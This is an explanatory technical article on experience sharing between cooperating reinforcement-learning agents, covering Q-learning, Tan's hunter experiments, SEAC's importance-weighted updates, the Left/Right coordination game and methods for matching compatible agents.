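# Experience sharing between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents: when it helps and when it harms

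## What agents share when they share experience

Experience sharing is a technique for training several agents at once in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One agent passes on records of what it did and what followed, and another trains on them while keeping its own rule for choosing actions. Researchers began studying the technique in the early 1990s, and its appeal has hardly changed. Trial and error is slow, so one agent's discoveries ought to help the others. Sharing sometimes does help, but it can also make no difference or slow the receiving agent's learning.

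### Learning from reward

Two warehouse robots might both be learning to fetch a box from the shelves and bring it to the loading dock. At each step, a robot observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as turning left or driving forward. It gets a reward of 10 for delivering a box and nothing otherwise. The smallest unit of experience is a transition, which consists of the robot's observation, its action, the reward it got and its next observation. A complete attempt at the task is an episode, which people who train language models usually call a rollout.

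The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. A good policy earns a high return, meaning the sum of rewards after a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, has shrunk the later ones. Since the reward for a delivery arrives long after the turn that made it possible, many algorithms learn a value estimate, Q(s, a): the robot's current guess at the return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects the guess after each transition:

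Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error is added to the old estimate. Suppose the robot values a left turn at 2, makes the turn, gets no reward, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 10. With γ = 0.9 the TD error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.7. A TD error far from zero means that the transition turned out much better or worse than the robot had estimated.

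Long-Ji Lin pointed out in the early 1990s that using a transition once and discarding it is wasteful, especially when it was rare or hard to obtain, and proposed experience replay (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019, *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The agent stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws its training samples from it. The deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, later made replay standard practice. Plain replay samples the buffer uniformly at random. Prioritized replay gives transition i a priority pᵢ, equal to the size of its TD error plus a small constant, and draws it with probability proportional to pᵢ raised to a chosen exponent. With an exponent of 1, a transition with an error of 7 is drawn about seven times as often as one with an error of 1. An exponent of 0 restores uniform sampling.

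Q-learning can learn from old transitions because its update uses only the consequence of an action and the value of the best next action, regardless of which policy chose the first one. It is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn from data produced by a policy other than the one in training (off-policy data). An on-policy method improves a policy using data that the same policy has just produced. Many on-policy methods have an actor-critic design, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates values, so that training can favour actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. On-policy methods need a correction to learn from off-policy data, usually the importance ratio, which is the learner's probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If another robot turned left with probability 0.5 and the learner would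 have done so with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, and the transition gets a fifth of its normal weight.

### Two learners in one warehouse

With more than one agent, the standard model is the Markov game. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, the probabilities of the next state given all the agents' actions, and a discount factor. What happens to one agent therefore depends on what the others do. In the partially observable version, each agent sees only its own observation of the state.

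This leads to non-stationarity, the change in an agent's environment caused by the other agents' learning. Suppose the first robot learns that the middle aisle is the fastest way to the dock. A week later the second robot has learned the same thing, and the aisle jams. The warehouse layout is the same, but the first robot's stored transitions no longer describe what happens when it takes that aisle.

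Records from the second robot, the sender, can show the first, the receiver, situations it has never encountered. A robot that has never delivered a box has only failures to learn from, and one successful delivery by its partner can show it what weeks of exploring alone might not. But the sender's records come from a different policy and perhaps a different situation. The sender may be smaller, or the aisle may have been free only because the receiver was elsewhere. Even identical robots face different environments, since each one's environment includes the other. Experiments have had mixed results. Souza and colleagues let two DQN agents exchange randomly chosen transitions while learning to balance a pole on a cart, and the pair learned no faster than a single agent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues obtained faster learning with SUPER, which sends only the transitions with the largest TD errors.

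### Five neighbouring ideas

Several other arrangements have similar names, and people often cite evidence about one in arguments about another. The most reliable way to distinguish them is by what the agents pass to each other.

In parameter sharing, all agents use and train one common network. Each robot runs its own copy and acts on its own observations, unlike in joint control, where a single policy picks every robot's action at once. The robots send training data to a central learner, which sends back network weights. In experience sharing, each agent keeps its own network, and the networks can become different. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov simulated agents that all used and updated one set of Q-values while pursuing rewards that appeared and expired at random places on a 20-by-20 grid. This helped agents that each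 lived in a separate copy of the world, but agents in the same world did much worse than independent learners. The benefit returned when the experimenters instead linked each agent to a counterpart in a parallel world. Their explanation is that a common policy removes the diversity that agents need when they compete for the same opportunities. Exchanging transitions leaves more room for diversity, though two agents that train on the same data may well become similar too.

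Action advice transmits a recommendation. In *CCKS*, Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026) present a current example, built for teams of independent learners. An agent broadcasts its observation, a compressed summary of the situation, its highest and lowest Q-values, and a measure of how undecided those values leave it. A teammate answers only if it has met that observation before, is no more undecided than the asker, and has a value estimate inside the asker's range. It sends its probability for each possible action and its own summary of the situation, but no record of its past actions or their results. Souza and colleagues point out that advice has to arrive while the student is still deciding, whereas transitions can wait for a batch at the end of an episode. Like shared experience, a skilled teacher's advice may be useless to a student in a different situation, which is why Zu and colleagues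 filter which teammates answer.

Messages sent during play carry information for use in the current episode. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), predators with limited vision search a grid for a stationary prey and learn when to communicate. If the channel is removed after training, the predators lose some of the information they act on. An agent trained on shared experience doesn't need a channel after training, because whatever it gained is already in its policy.

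When agents share rewards, they share only a number. POSGGym's *Predator Prey* environment can reward every predator for each capture or only the predators that took part. A shared reward changes what the agents aim for, but an idle predator cannot learn from it how its teammates caught the prey. Sharing rewards also creates the problem of working out whose actions earned the reward, known as credit assignment.

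The setup most similar to experience sharing has many actors sending data to one learner. In *PAC Guarantees for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Restricted Communication* (2019), agents send their transitions to a common learner, which returns a Q-function, and each agent then takes the action that function rates highest. The agents send the same messages as in experience sharing, but there is only one learner, so the question of whether a second learner with its own policy and history could use the data does not arise.

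### Whitehead's analysis of search

The theoretical case for sharing goes back to *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991). The paper starts with a single Q-learner whose estimates are all zero and which receives a reward only on entering a goal state. Until it first reaches the goal, its estimates stay at zero, so it chooses actions at random.

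To calculate how long the wandering lasts, Whitehead assumed a world in which every action has an inverse and no state lies more than k steps from the goal. The numbers of actions that lead one step closer, one step farther away, or neither are the same in every state short of the outer edge. The search then reduces to a random walk along a line. Its length depends mainly on P₊, the share of the distance-changing actions that lead away from the goal. If P₊ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with k, with base P₊ / (1 − P₊). At P₊ = 0.55 the base is about 1.22, so every ten steps of extra depth multiply the search time roughly sevenfold. Whitehead expected P₊ to be above one half in many interesting problems. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will usually be moving away from a finished engine.

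Whitehead's remedy was "learning by watching", in which each agent observes the states, actions and rewards of all the others and trains on them as if they were its own. Whitehead proved that, for n equally ignorant agents, the expected time to learn the best path falls towards its minimum at a rate of 1/n. The agents search in parallel, and the rest learn from whichever finds the goal first. The proof assumes that every agent can watch all the others and recognise each state, action and reward correctly, assumptions that Whitehead called overly simplistic. It also assumes that the watched agents perform similar tasks.

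A speedup by a factor of n is small compared with exponential growth in search time. At P₊ = 0.55, a hundred robots would make the search a hundred times faster, but about 23 more steps of depth would cancel the gain. Whitehead acknowledged that a naive population may still need exponential time. Adding one skilled role model helps far more. The learner can then find the best path in time proportional to the length of that path, however large the world, provided it abandons any attempt that hasn't succeeded within a set number of steps and starts again. It needs these restarts because a skilled agent's records cover only the states that a skilled agent visits, so they don't help a beginner who has strayed from the path. Price and Boutilier, in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, later developed the mentor idea for agents that learn a model of their world, using observations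 of a mentor to fill in regions the learner had not visited.

Berenji and Vengerov take the 1/n result to mean that K agents learning for N steps can at best match one agent learning for K × N steps. Their own agents, which had a joint policy but were placed in separate worlds, exceeded that limit. This does not refute the theorem, because their agents observed only part of the state, while Whitehead's observed all of it. Their result also concerns parameter sharing rather than the exchange of records.

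### Tan's hunters

Most later work cites the experiments in Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), published two years after Whitehead's analysis. Tan compared cooperating Q-learners with the same number of independent ones. Hunters chased randomly moving prey on a square grid, moving one cell at a time in one of four directions. A hunter received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. It observed only the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited distance, or a default signal if no prey was in view. Each trial ended with the first capture, and Tan measured performance by the average number of steps per trial.

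Tan tested hunter agents that shared sensations, policies or episodes. Only sharing episodes would now be called experience sharing. Sharing sensations is communication during play, and using a common policy is parameter sharing.

The sensation experiments, reported in one of the field's founding papers, first paired a hunter with a scout that could not catch prey but reported what it saw. The hunter used the scout's report whenever it had no prey in view itself. This helped, especially when the scout could see farther. Then two hunters scouted for each other. They beat independent hunters both during and after training when they had the longest sight. With the shortest sight, they did worse than independent hunters during training, because a short-sighted scout could not stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

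To test sharing policies and episodes, Tan used one prey and two hunters, either of which could catch the prey alone, and plotted the first 500 trials. In one version, both hunters used and updated a single policy. In another, they kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In the episode version, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the whole sequence of sensations, actions and rewards that led to the capture, and the partner replayed it to update its own policy. The losing hunter did not send its record of the trial, so the sharing was already somewhat selective.

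All of these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, and statistical tests confirmed the difference. Given enough trials, however, the independent hunters reached the same level. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any one way of sharing between peers beat the others. Learning was fastest when the episodes came from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey, which is consistent with Whitehead's result on role models.

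Tan also put upper bounds on the amount of communication. Let E be the number of bits needed to record one sensation, one action and one reward. A hunter that uses a common policy sends at most E bits per step. A hunter that exchanges episodes sends at most (N − 1) × E, where N is the number of hunters, so the two amounts are about equal for a pair. Averaging policies takes up to (N − 1) × P × F, where P is the size of a whole policy and F the frequency of exchange. For example, a hunter that sees four cells in every direction can distinguish 81 prey positions plus "no prey in view", so with four actions its policy has 328 entries. Sending all of them every 10 steps comes to about 33 entries per step, compared with at most one record per step for episodes. Sending them every 200 steps comes to fewer than two entries per step. But the best interval changed with the hunters' range of sight,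 so a designer could not simply choose the one that required the least communication.

In the last set of experiments, a capture required two hunters at or next to the prey, and training ran to 10,000 trials. Independent hunters did badly because they could not tell whether a partner was near. Hunters that could also see their partner started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but then overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their sensations with each other started slower still but finished best. Tan inferred from the saved steps that the hunters had learned some form of herding. That inference looks less safe after *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), in which trained predators on a 5-by-5 grid caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but tests found real coordination in only two.

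Tan also saw an advantage in sharing episodes between different kinds of hunters. Sharing or averaging a policy requires hunters of the same kind, but any hunter that can interpret an episode can use it, including one with a different range of sight. Tan supported this with the expert experiment, which showed that beginners can benefit from the episodes of a much better policy. It did not show how well a hunter learns from episodes recorded with a different range of sight.

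## Checking whether one agent's experience is valid for another

A receiver can safely train on a sender's transition if, in the sender's position and with the same observation and action, it would have had the same probability of each reward and next observation. Tan argues that any hunter able to interpret an episode can use it, but does not address this condition. If the condition fails, a hunter may interpret the episode correctly and still learn something false from it.

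### What has to match

Gerstgrasser and colleagues require the game to be "anonymous", meaning that all agents have the same possible actions and observations, and the environment reacts identically to each of them. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) use a similar condition in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call agents homogeneous if renumbering them would leave the game's behaviour unchanged, which also requires identical reward functions.

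Neither condition requires the agents to behave alike. In the pursuit game where SUPER more than doubled the reward of independent learners, for example, the pursuers have to tag their target from different directions.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways agents can differ, which are what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, what earns them reward, and their policies. To test their measures of these differences, Hu and colleagues built groups of agents that received their observations in different orders, had different top speeds, attracted or repelled nearby objects, or had to reach different landmarks. Any of these differences would make one group's transitions partly wrong for the other. Off-policy methods are designed to handle differences in policy, but these differences become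 harmful when agents' rewards depend on their partners, as the Left/Right game below shows.

One agent's experience can be valid for a physically different agent if the record includes the difference. In level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents of different skill levels collect food, each agent observes everyone's level. A record of a level-1 agent failing to collect a level-2 food item alone therefore includes the agent's level and is true of any level-1 agent. Without the level, the same record would mislead a stronger agent that received it.

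### SEAC's two assumptions

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stated their conditions as formulas. Their method, SEAC, trains each agent on every agent's data and corrects with importance ratios. The derivation covers two agents that both see the full state and rests on two assumptions.

Reward independence means that an agent's reward depends on its own action but not the other agent's, with the other agent treated as part of the environment. If agent 1 takes action a and the state changes from s to s′, its reward R¹(s, (a, ·), s′) is the same for every action of agent 2, which the dot represents.

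Symmetry means that there is a function f that makes the two agents trade places in any state, such that

R¹(f(s), (a₂, a₁), f(s′)) = R²(s, (a₁, a₂), s′)

and the probabilities of the next state match in the same way. If the second warehouse robot earns 10 for unloading at the dock, the first robot, put in its place, would earn 10 too. With both assumptions in hand, agent 1 can treat agent 2's reward as the one it would have received itself.

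Reward independence is doubtful wherever agents have to act together, as they do in several of SEAC's own test tasks. In its predator-prey task, at least two of the three predators must be next to the prey to catch it. In the cooperative version of foraging, all the agents must load at the same time to collect any item. In the StarCraft battles, the only reward is 1 for a win or −1 for a defeat, and the outcome depends on the whole team.

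The formula compares rewards for a given next state, so it can hold even when the partner's actions affect the outcome. If two predators are beside the prey in s′, the reward is 1 however the partner got there. But the partner still affects the probability of reaching s′, and SEAC's importance ratio does not correct for that. In ordinary foraging, the formula fails because the next state shows that the food is gone but not who loaded it. Agents that load an item together divide the credit in proportion to their levels, so a level-1 agent that loads a level-1 item alone earns twice as much as one that loads it with another level-1 agent.

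The gap also appears in the derivation. If agent 1 takes agent 2's place, its partner should behave like agent 2, so the derivation draws the partner's action from agent 2's policy. But in the data agent 2 collected, its partner was agent 1, acting on its own policy. SEAC still improved learning on some of these tasks. A likely reason is that its agents' policies stayed similar, with most importance ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, so it made little difference which agent was the partner.

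### Left and Right

The problem is clearest when the policies differ greatly. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the XOR game, in which two agents each choose once between two actions. Both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. The game is symmetric, so it passes every test of anonymity.

Suppose that agent A has settled on Left and agent B on Right, and that each independently deviates 10% of the time. When A plays Left, B is playing Right 90% of the time, so A's estimate for Left is 0.90. Right earns A a reward only when B deviates, so A's estimate for Right is 0.10. B's estimates are reversed, with 0.10 for Left and 0.90 for Right.

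Now A mixes B's records into its own, giving each one weight w. Over 100 rounds, A has 10 records of playing Right, one of them rewarded, and B has 90, of which 81 were rewarded. At w = 0.1, B's 90 records count as 9 and its 81 rewards as 8.1, so A's estimate for Right becomes (1 + 8.1) / (10 + 9), or about 0.48. This is almost five times A's original estimate of 0.1, despite the small weight, because A seldom plays Right and has few records of its own. A's estimate for Left hardly changes. At w = 1, A's estimates for Left and Right are both 0.82.

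| Weight of B's records | Left | Right | Left, with importance ratios | Right, with importance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal estimates, A has no reason to prefer Left and B, training on the same pool, has no reason to prefer Right, so the agents lose their separate roles. The pair used to earn an average of 0.82 per round. They now earn an average of 0.5 if each picks at random, and nothing if both break the tie in the same way. Fu and colleagues prove that 0.5 is the most a common policy can earn here, because if both agents play Left with probability α, their actions differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half. Separate policies trained by following the gradient of the reward can reach 1.

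Importance ratios do not fix this. A plays Left nine times as often as B does, so B's records of Left get a ratio of 9 and its records of Right a ratio of 1/9. The ratios correct how often each action appears in the pool and limit the damage at low weights, but they don't change the reward recorded for each action. B earned those rewards with A as its partner, and A needs to know what happens with B as its partner. At w = 1 the evidence from the two partners cancels out and both estimates come to 0.5. That would be right for a partner that plays Left half the time, but neither agent has such a partner.

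Adding another ratio for the partner's action would correct the estimates. A's real partner plays Right nine times as often as B's partner did, so a record in which B played Left and A played Right would count nine times as much, and one in which both played Left would count a ninth as much. The estimate for Left from B's data would then be 0.90, which matches the one from A's own data. However, senders would have to record what their partners did and how likely each action was. Training would also be very noisy, because a combination that occurs once in a hundred rounds would have a weight of 9 × 9 = 81.

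### Adding identity to the observation

A more common remedy, which also takes less computation, is to label each observation with the identity of the agent that made it. Terry and colleagues proved that, with these labels, agents that share one network's parameters can in principle each still have their best policy. Labelled observations from different agents never coincide, so the network can represent any collection of separate policies.

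In the Left/Right game, B's records now update the estimates for "Left, as B" and "Right, as B", and A's own estimates return to 0.90 and 0.10. If the agents keep their estimates in a table, this removes the error completely, but A no longer learns anything from B. A neural network is a compromise between separating the agents' experience and sharing it. Its estimates for different labels depend on the same weights, so what it learns from one agent can carry over to the other where their situations are alike.

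*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well identity labels work in practice by comparing separate networks, one common network and one common network with labels. One game rewarded agents for choosing different actions, and another rewarded them for choosing the same one. When two agents had to differ, separate networks scored 0.88, the labelled network 0.64 and the common network 0.50. With sixteen agents, the scores fell to 0.64, 0.13 and 0.06. When sixteen agents had to match, the ranking reversed, with the common network scoring a perfect 1.00, the labelled network 0.55 and separate networks 0.07.

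Tessera and colleagues trace the labelled network's weakness to conflicting updates, in which two agents with similar observations but different roles push the same weights in opposite directions. When they removed the observation and left only the label, the conflict almost disappeared and the score in the differing game improved, though few real tasks can be done without observations. Their remedy is a second network that generates each agent's weights from its identity. These results concern parameter sharing, but an agent that trains its own network on all agents' labelled transitions would mix the same updates, so it could well meet the same conflict.

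Labelling a record with the partner's action preserves more of its value, because Left against Right earns 1 no matter which agent plays Left. A can pool both agents' records to estimate the reward for each pair of actions, then weight those estimates by how often B plays each action. This again gives 0.90 for Left and 0.10 for Right. The method works well for two agents with two actions each, but the number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

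Agents can also get their roles at random. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), every agent draws a random number at each step and sees all the draws. The resulting order determines which teammates each agent pays attention to when choosing an action. With this method, agents sharing one policy solved the Left/Right game every time, while deterministic alternatives stayed near 0.5. Because the draw determines the role, a record of what the higher-ranked agent did would be meaningful to either agent, as long as both follow the same convention. The paper does not explore this possible benefit for experience sharing.

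Losing distinct roles only matters if the task rewards them. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out when that happens for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose two robots serve two docks, each dock's score is the highest effort any one robot gives it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. Two specialists earn 1, whereas two identical robots that split their time evenly earn 0.5. If each dock's score is the average effort instead, specialists gain nothing over identical robots. Amir and colleagues also found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared as agents' observations became richer, because one policy can produce different behaviour from different observations. Identical policies do so badly in the Left/Right game because both agents see exactly the same thing.

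### Finding compatible agents while they learn

In a large system, only some pairs of agents will be compatible, and which pairs are compatible will change as the agents learn. *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems* (Garant, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure for finding the compatible pairs. Each agent in its network receives tasks and either processes them or forwards them to a neighbour. An agent that receives too many tasks from outside may need to forward some, while an agent beside an overloaded neighbour has to avoid sending tasks there. Both agents have the same actions, but either could learn the wrong behaviour from the other's experience.

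Garant and colleagues reject the obvious approach of comparing the agents' policies or Q-values. Early in training, those estimates rest on too few samples to be reliable, and because a Markov game can have several optimal policies, two agents with the same problem may solve it differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) adds more recent support for their position. It approximates learned policies with logical rules and measures how far apart the rules are. The policies of two warehouse robots became steadily more alike during training, but in a game against an adversary, teammates trained for the same task ended up nearly as different from each other as from their opponent.

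Garant and colleagues compare circumstances instead, through supervisors that each oversee a group of agents. The procedure repeats every K steps:

1. Each agent reports its last K transitions to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor computes a few features of each agent's surroundings at every step and averages them over the interval. The result is the agent's context summary. In the experiments the features were the agent's load relative to its neighbours' and the rates at which those neighbours received tasks from outside and from other agents.
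3. The supervisor clusters agents whose summaries are close together, then draws sharing partners at random within each cluster.
4. Each agent receives all the transitions that its partners recorded in the interval, and trains on them with an off-policy method.

Closeness here means the Mahalanobis distance, which for two summaries u and v is

d(u, v) = √( (u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. It measures each gap against the normal spread of that feature and avoids counting correlated features twice. If load has a standard deviation of 10 and an arrival rate one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, a gap of 5 in load counts as half a unit and a gap of 0.2 in the rate as two units. The distance is then √(0.25 + 4), or about 2.1.

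The random draw is supposed to favour close pairs, but the paper's formula makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the distance. This would favour the most dissimilar pairs, so a minus sign seems to be missing.

Because the features describe what an agent's neighbours are doing, this method can detect differences between agents that a symmetry test misses. In the Left/Right game, a suitable feature would be how often an agent's partner plays Left. It is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so a supervisor would have good reason not to share experience between them.

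The main experiment used a lattice of 100 agents, and the example that Garant and colleagues plot ran for 10,000 steps. Tasks took 10 steps on average. The experiment varied where tasks arrived (the edge or the centre of the network), how often they arrived (eleven rates) and the number of supervisors (zero, one, four or nine). With five trials of each combination, there were 440 runs. The score was the area under the curve of service time, the time from a task's creation to its completion, so a smaller area means faster learning.

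A single supervisor that could match any two agents cut the area nearly in half compared with no sharing. Nine supervisors, each choosing among about ten agents, still cut it by more than 25%. With nine supervisors, the improvement grew from roughly 30% in a network of 100 agents to a median of 40% in a network of 729, as each supervisor had more agents to choose from.

Two further tests by Garant and colleagues bear on whether the matching mattered. In the first, they tried eight reporting intervals, with ten trials of each, and performance got worse as the interval grew. An agent's circumstances change over a long interval, so its report mixes several contexts and the receiver learns an average that may suit none of them. In the second, they added random noise to the context features. Once the noise was at least as large as the features' own variation, the matching was effectively random.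 The average benefit vanished, and sharing was as likely to double the area as to halve it. This is the study's nearest substitute for a condition it lacks, in which every agent shares with every other regardless of context. The result suggests that badly matched sharing helps in some runs and harms in others more than it causes a steady loss, which could make the problem hard to notice in a handful of runs.

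### Similarity measures since 2025

*FAST* (2025) notes that there is no universally accepted framework for comparing policies and agents. Its method turns images of the environment and a written description of each task into vectors. It then uses a similarity threshold to determine whether one task's policy guides another's training. The method includes the descriptions to distinguish tasks that look alike but have different goals.

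In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025) use the agents' own data to measure similarity. Each agent summarises 128 records of state, action and reward by comparing them with 50 fixed, random reference points shared by all agents. It accepts a peer's policy only if the cosine similarity of their summaries exceeds 0.5 and the peer is performing better. The performance condition is needed because poorly trained agents often look more similar than they are. On 28 navigation tasks, the communicating agents reached a total return of 26.0, against 9.6 for isolated ones, and failed on two tasks on average, compared with 18 for the isolated agents. However, each agent had its own task, so no agent's experience depended on who its partner was.

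Hu and colleagues measure each kind of difference separately. For agents i and j, the distance is

d = ∫ D[ Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x) ] p(x) dx

where F is the function in question (for example, what reward follows from a state and the agents' actions), D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and p(x) weights each situation by how often it occurs in training. A neural network learns to approximate these functions from the agents' transitions when the true ones are unknown.

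Hu and colleagues use the distances to regroup agents for parameter sharing at intervals. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on every task they tried, but trained at about 71% of the speed of a single network shared by all agents. The computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. For experience sharing, the distances would have to include policy, because A and B in the Left/Right game differ only in what they do and the other four distances between them are all zero.

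Like *FAST*, both of these methods transfer policies or network weights, so they are only indirect evidence about exchanging transitions. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025), a study of mobile networks, base stations do exchange transitions, and they decide where to send them according to the radio interference between their cells. Interference is easy to measure and clearly relevant to the task, but it indicates how strongly two stations affect each other, not whether their transitions are interchangeable.

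### Agents of different kinds

When agents have different actions or sensors, they have trouble even interpreting each other's records. Garant and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only agents with the same number of neighbours, since an agent with three neighbours has fewer places to forward a task than one with four. Terry and colleagues pad the shorter observations and action lists with zeros until all have the same length. The data then fit one network, but action 3 might still mean "lift" for one robot and "turn" for another. Padding works for parameter sharing because identity labels let the network distinguish these meanings. To learn from the actions of a different kind of agent, a receiver needs a translation between the two sets of actions. Language models with different vocabularies have a similar problem.

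Other differences are easier to handle. If two robots move identically and differ only in their goals, the receiver can replace the reward in each record with the one it would have earned, if it can calculate that reward from the record. If they differ in speed, the receiver can still use the sender's record of where the shelves are, but not its record of how long a trip takes.

Predicting whether a particular record will help a particular receiver remains hard, and *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the challenges of sharing experience. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not expect SUPER's reliance on the sender's TD error to work when agents are entirely asymmetric, and they suggest trying the receiver's TD error instead. But in the Left/Right game, when B plays Right and earns 1, A's own estimate for Right is 0.10, so the record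 has a TD error of 0.90 for A. If A chose the records with the largest errors, it would select exactly those that make it lose its role.

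## Training on every agent's experience

The simplest way to share experience is to train each agent on all the agents' experience, as Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) does. Christianos and colleagues built SEAC on an on-policy actor-critic method, so each update has to correct for actions that other agents' policies chose.

### One update in SEAC

Agent i has two networks of its own. Its policy πᵢ(a | o) gives the probability of action a after observation o, and its critic Vᵢ(o) estimates the return from that point. At each training step, the agent minimises a policy loss with one term for its own transition and one for the transition of every other agent k:

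policy loss = − δᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) − λ Σₖ wₖ δₖ log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ)

Here δₖ = rₖ + γVᵢ(o′ₖ) − Vᵢ(oₖ) is the TD error of agent k's transition, calculated with agent i's critic. The importance ratio is wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ), so each record has to include the sender's probability. The constant λ sets the overall weight of other agents' data. Minimising this loss makes an action more likely when its TD error is positive and less likely when it is negative. The critic minimises the squared errors with the same weights:

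value loss = δᵢ² + λ Σₖ wₖ δₖ²

Suppose the second warehouse robot drives forward onto the dock with a box and earns 10. Its policy assigned that action a probability of 0.4, while the first robot's policy assigns it 0.2 in the same position. The first robot's critic values the position at 2 and the one after the delivery at 0. The TD error is 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 and the ratio is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so with λ = 1 the record has the same effect as an error of 4.

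If the first robot stores its policy as a table of preferences, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, and the learning rate is 0.1, its probability of driving forward rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Its value estimate rises from 2 to 2.4. If it had made the delivery itself, the probability would have risen to 0.37 and the estimate to 2.8. The first robot may have been driving along an empty aisle at the time, with a TD error near zero, and it would then have learned almost nothing from its own transition.

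Four agents that share all their experience compute 16 such terms per step, compared with four for independent learners. In tests by Christianos and colleagues, this increased processing time by only 0.4% to 3.9%, because the networks were small and simulating the environment was often the slowest part.

### What the importance ratio corrects

The ratio corrects only for how often each action occurs in a given situation, not for how often the situation occurs. If the second robot spends half its time near the dock and the first never gets there, the first still trains on all the records from the dock. An exact correction would also multiply each record's weight by how often the first robot visits that position relative to the second. Here that factor is zero, so the record of the delivery would be discarded. Omitting the factor biases the training data, but it also accounts for much of the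 benefit of sharing, since the first robot learns about places it cannot yet reach.

The ratio also doesn't correct for partners' behaviour, which is why it failed in the Left/Right game. Nor does it fully correct the five-step returns that SEAC used in its experiments. The formulas above cover one step and need one ratio, but five-step returns add up the rewards of five steps before relying on the critic, so a full correction would also need a ratio for each later action.

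The correction also slows the spread of some discoveries, because a receiver learns least from a success when its own policy has almost ruled out the action that produced it. If the first robot drove forward with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 0.025 and the delivery would count as an error of only 0.2.

### Results on sparse-reward tasks

Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with independent actor-critic agents and with agents that all use and train a single policy. They ran each method on ten tasks with rare rewards, using five random seeds per task. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for the six tasks on which they also ran other multi-agent algorithms. Warehouse returns are the robots' total deliveries in 500 steps, and foraging returns are the fraction of food collected.

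| Task | Independent | Single policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10×20, four agents | 13.75 ± 1.26 | 9.53 ± 0.83 | 23.96 ± 1.92 |
| Warehouse, 10×11, four agents | 40.10 ± 5.60 | 36.79 ± 2.36 | 45.11 ± 2.90 |
| Predator-prey, three predators | −0.04 ± 0.13 | −0.04 ± 0.10 | 1.93 ± 0.13 |
| Foraging, 15×15, three agents | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.09 |
| Cooperative foraging, 8×8, two agents | 0.37 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.08 |
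| StarCraft, three marines | −0.13 ± 0.01 | −0.14 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.03 |

SEAC's advantage was largest where exploration was hard. In the larger warehouse, its robots made 74% more deliveries than robots that learned independently, and in predator-prey only the SEAC agents learned to catch the prey. In the smaller warehouse, the gain over independent learning was about 12%, less than the standard deviation of the independent runs. On the easiest foraging task, which isn't in the table, the three methods did not differ significantly. SEAC also scored better in StarCraft, but its marines had learned to run away rather than to win.

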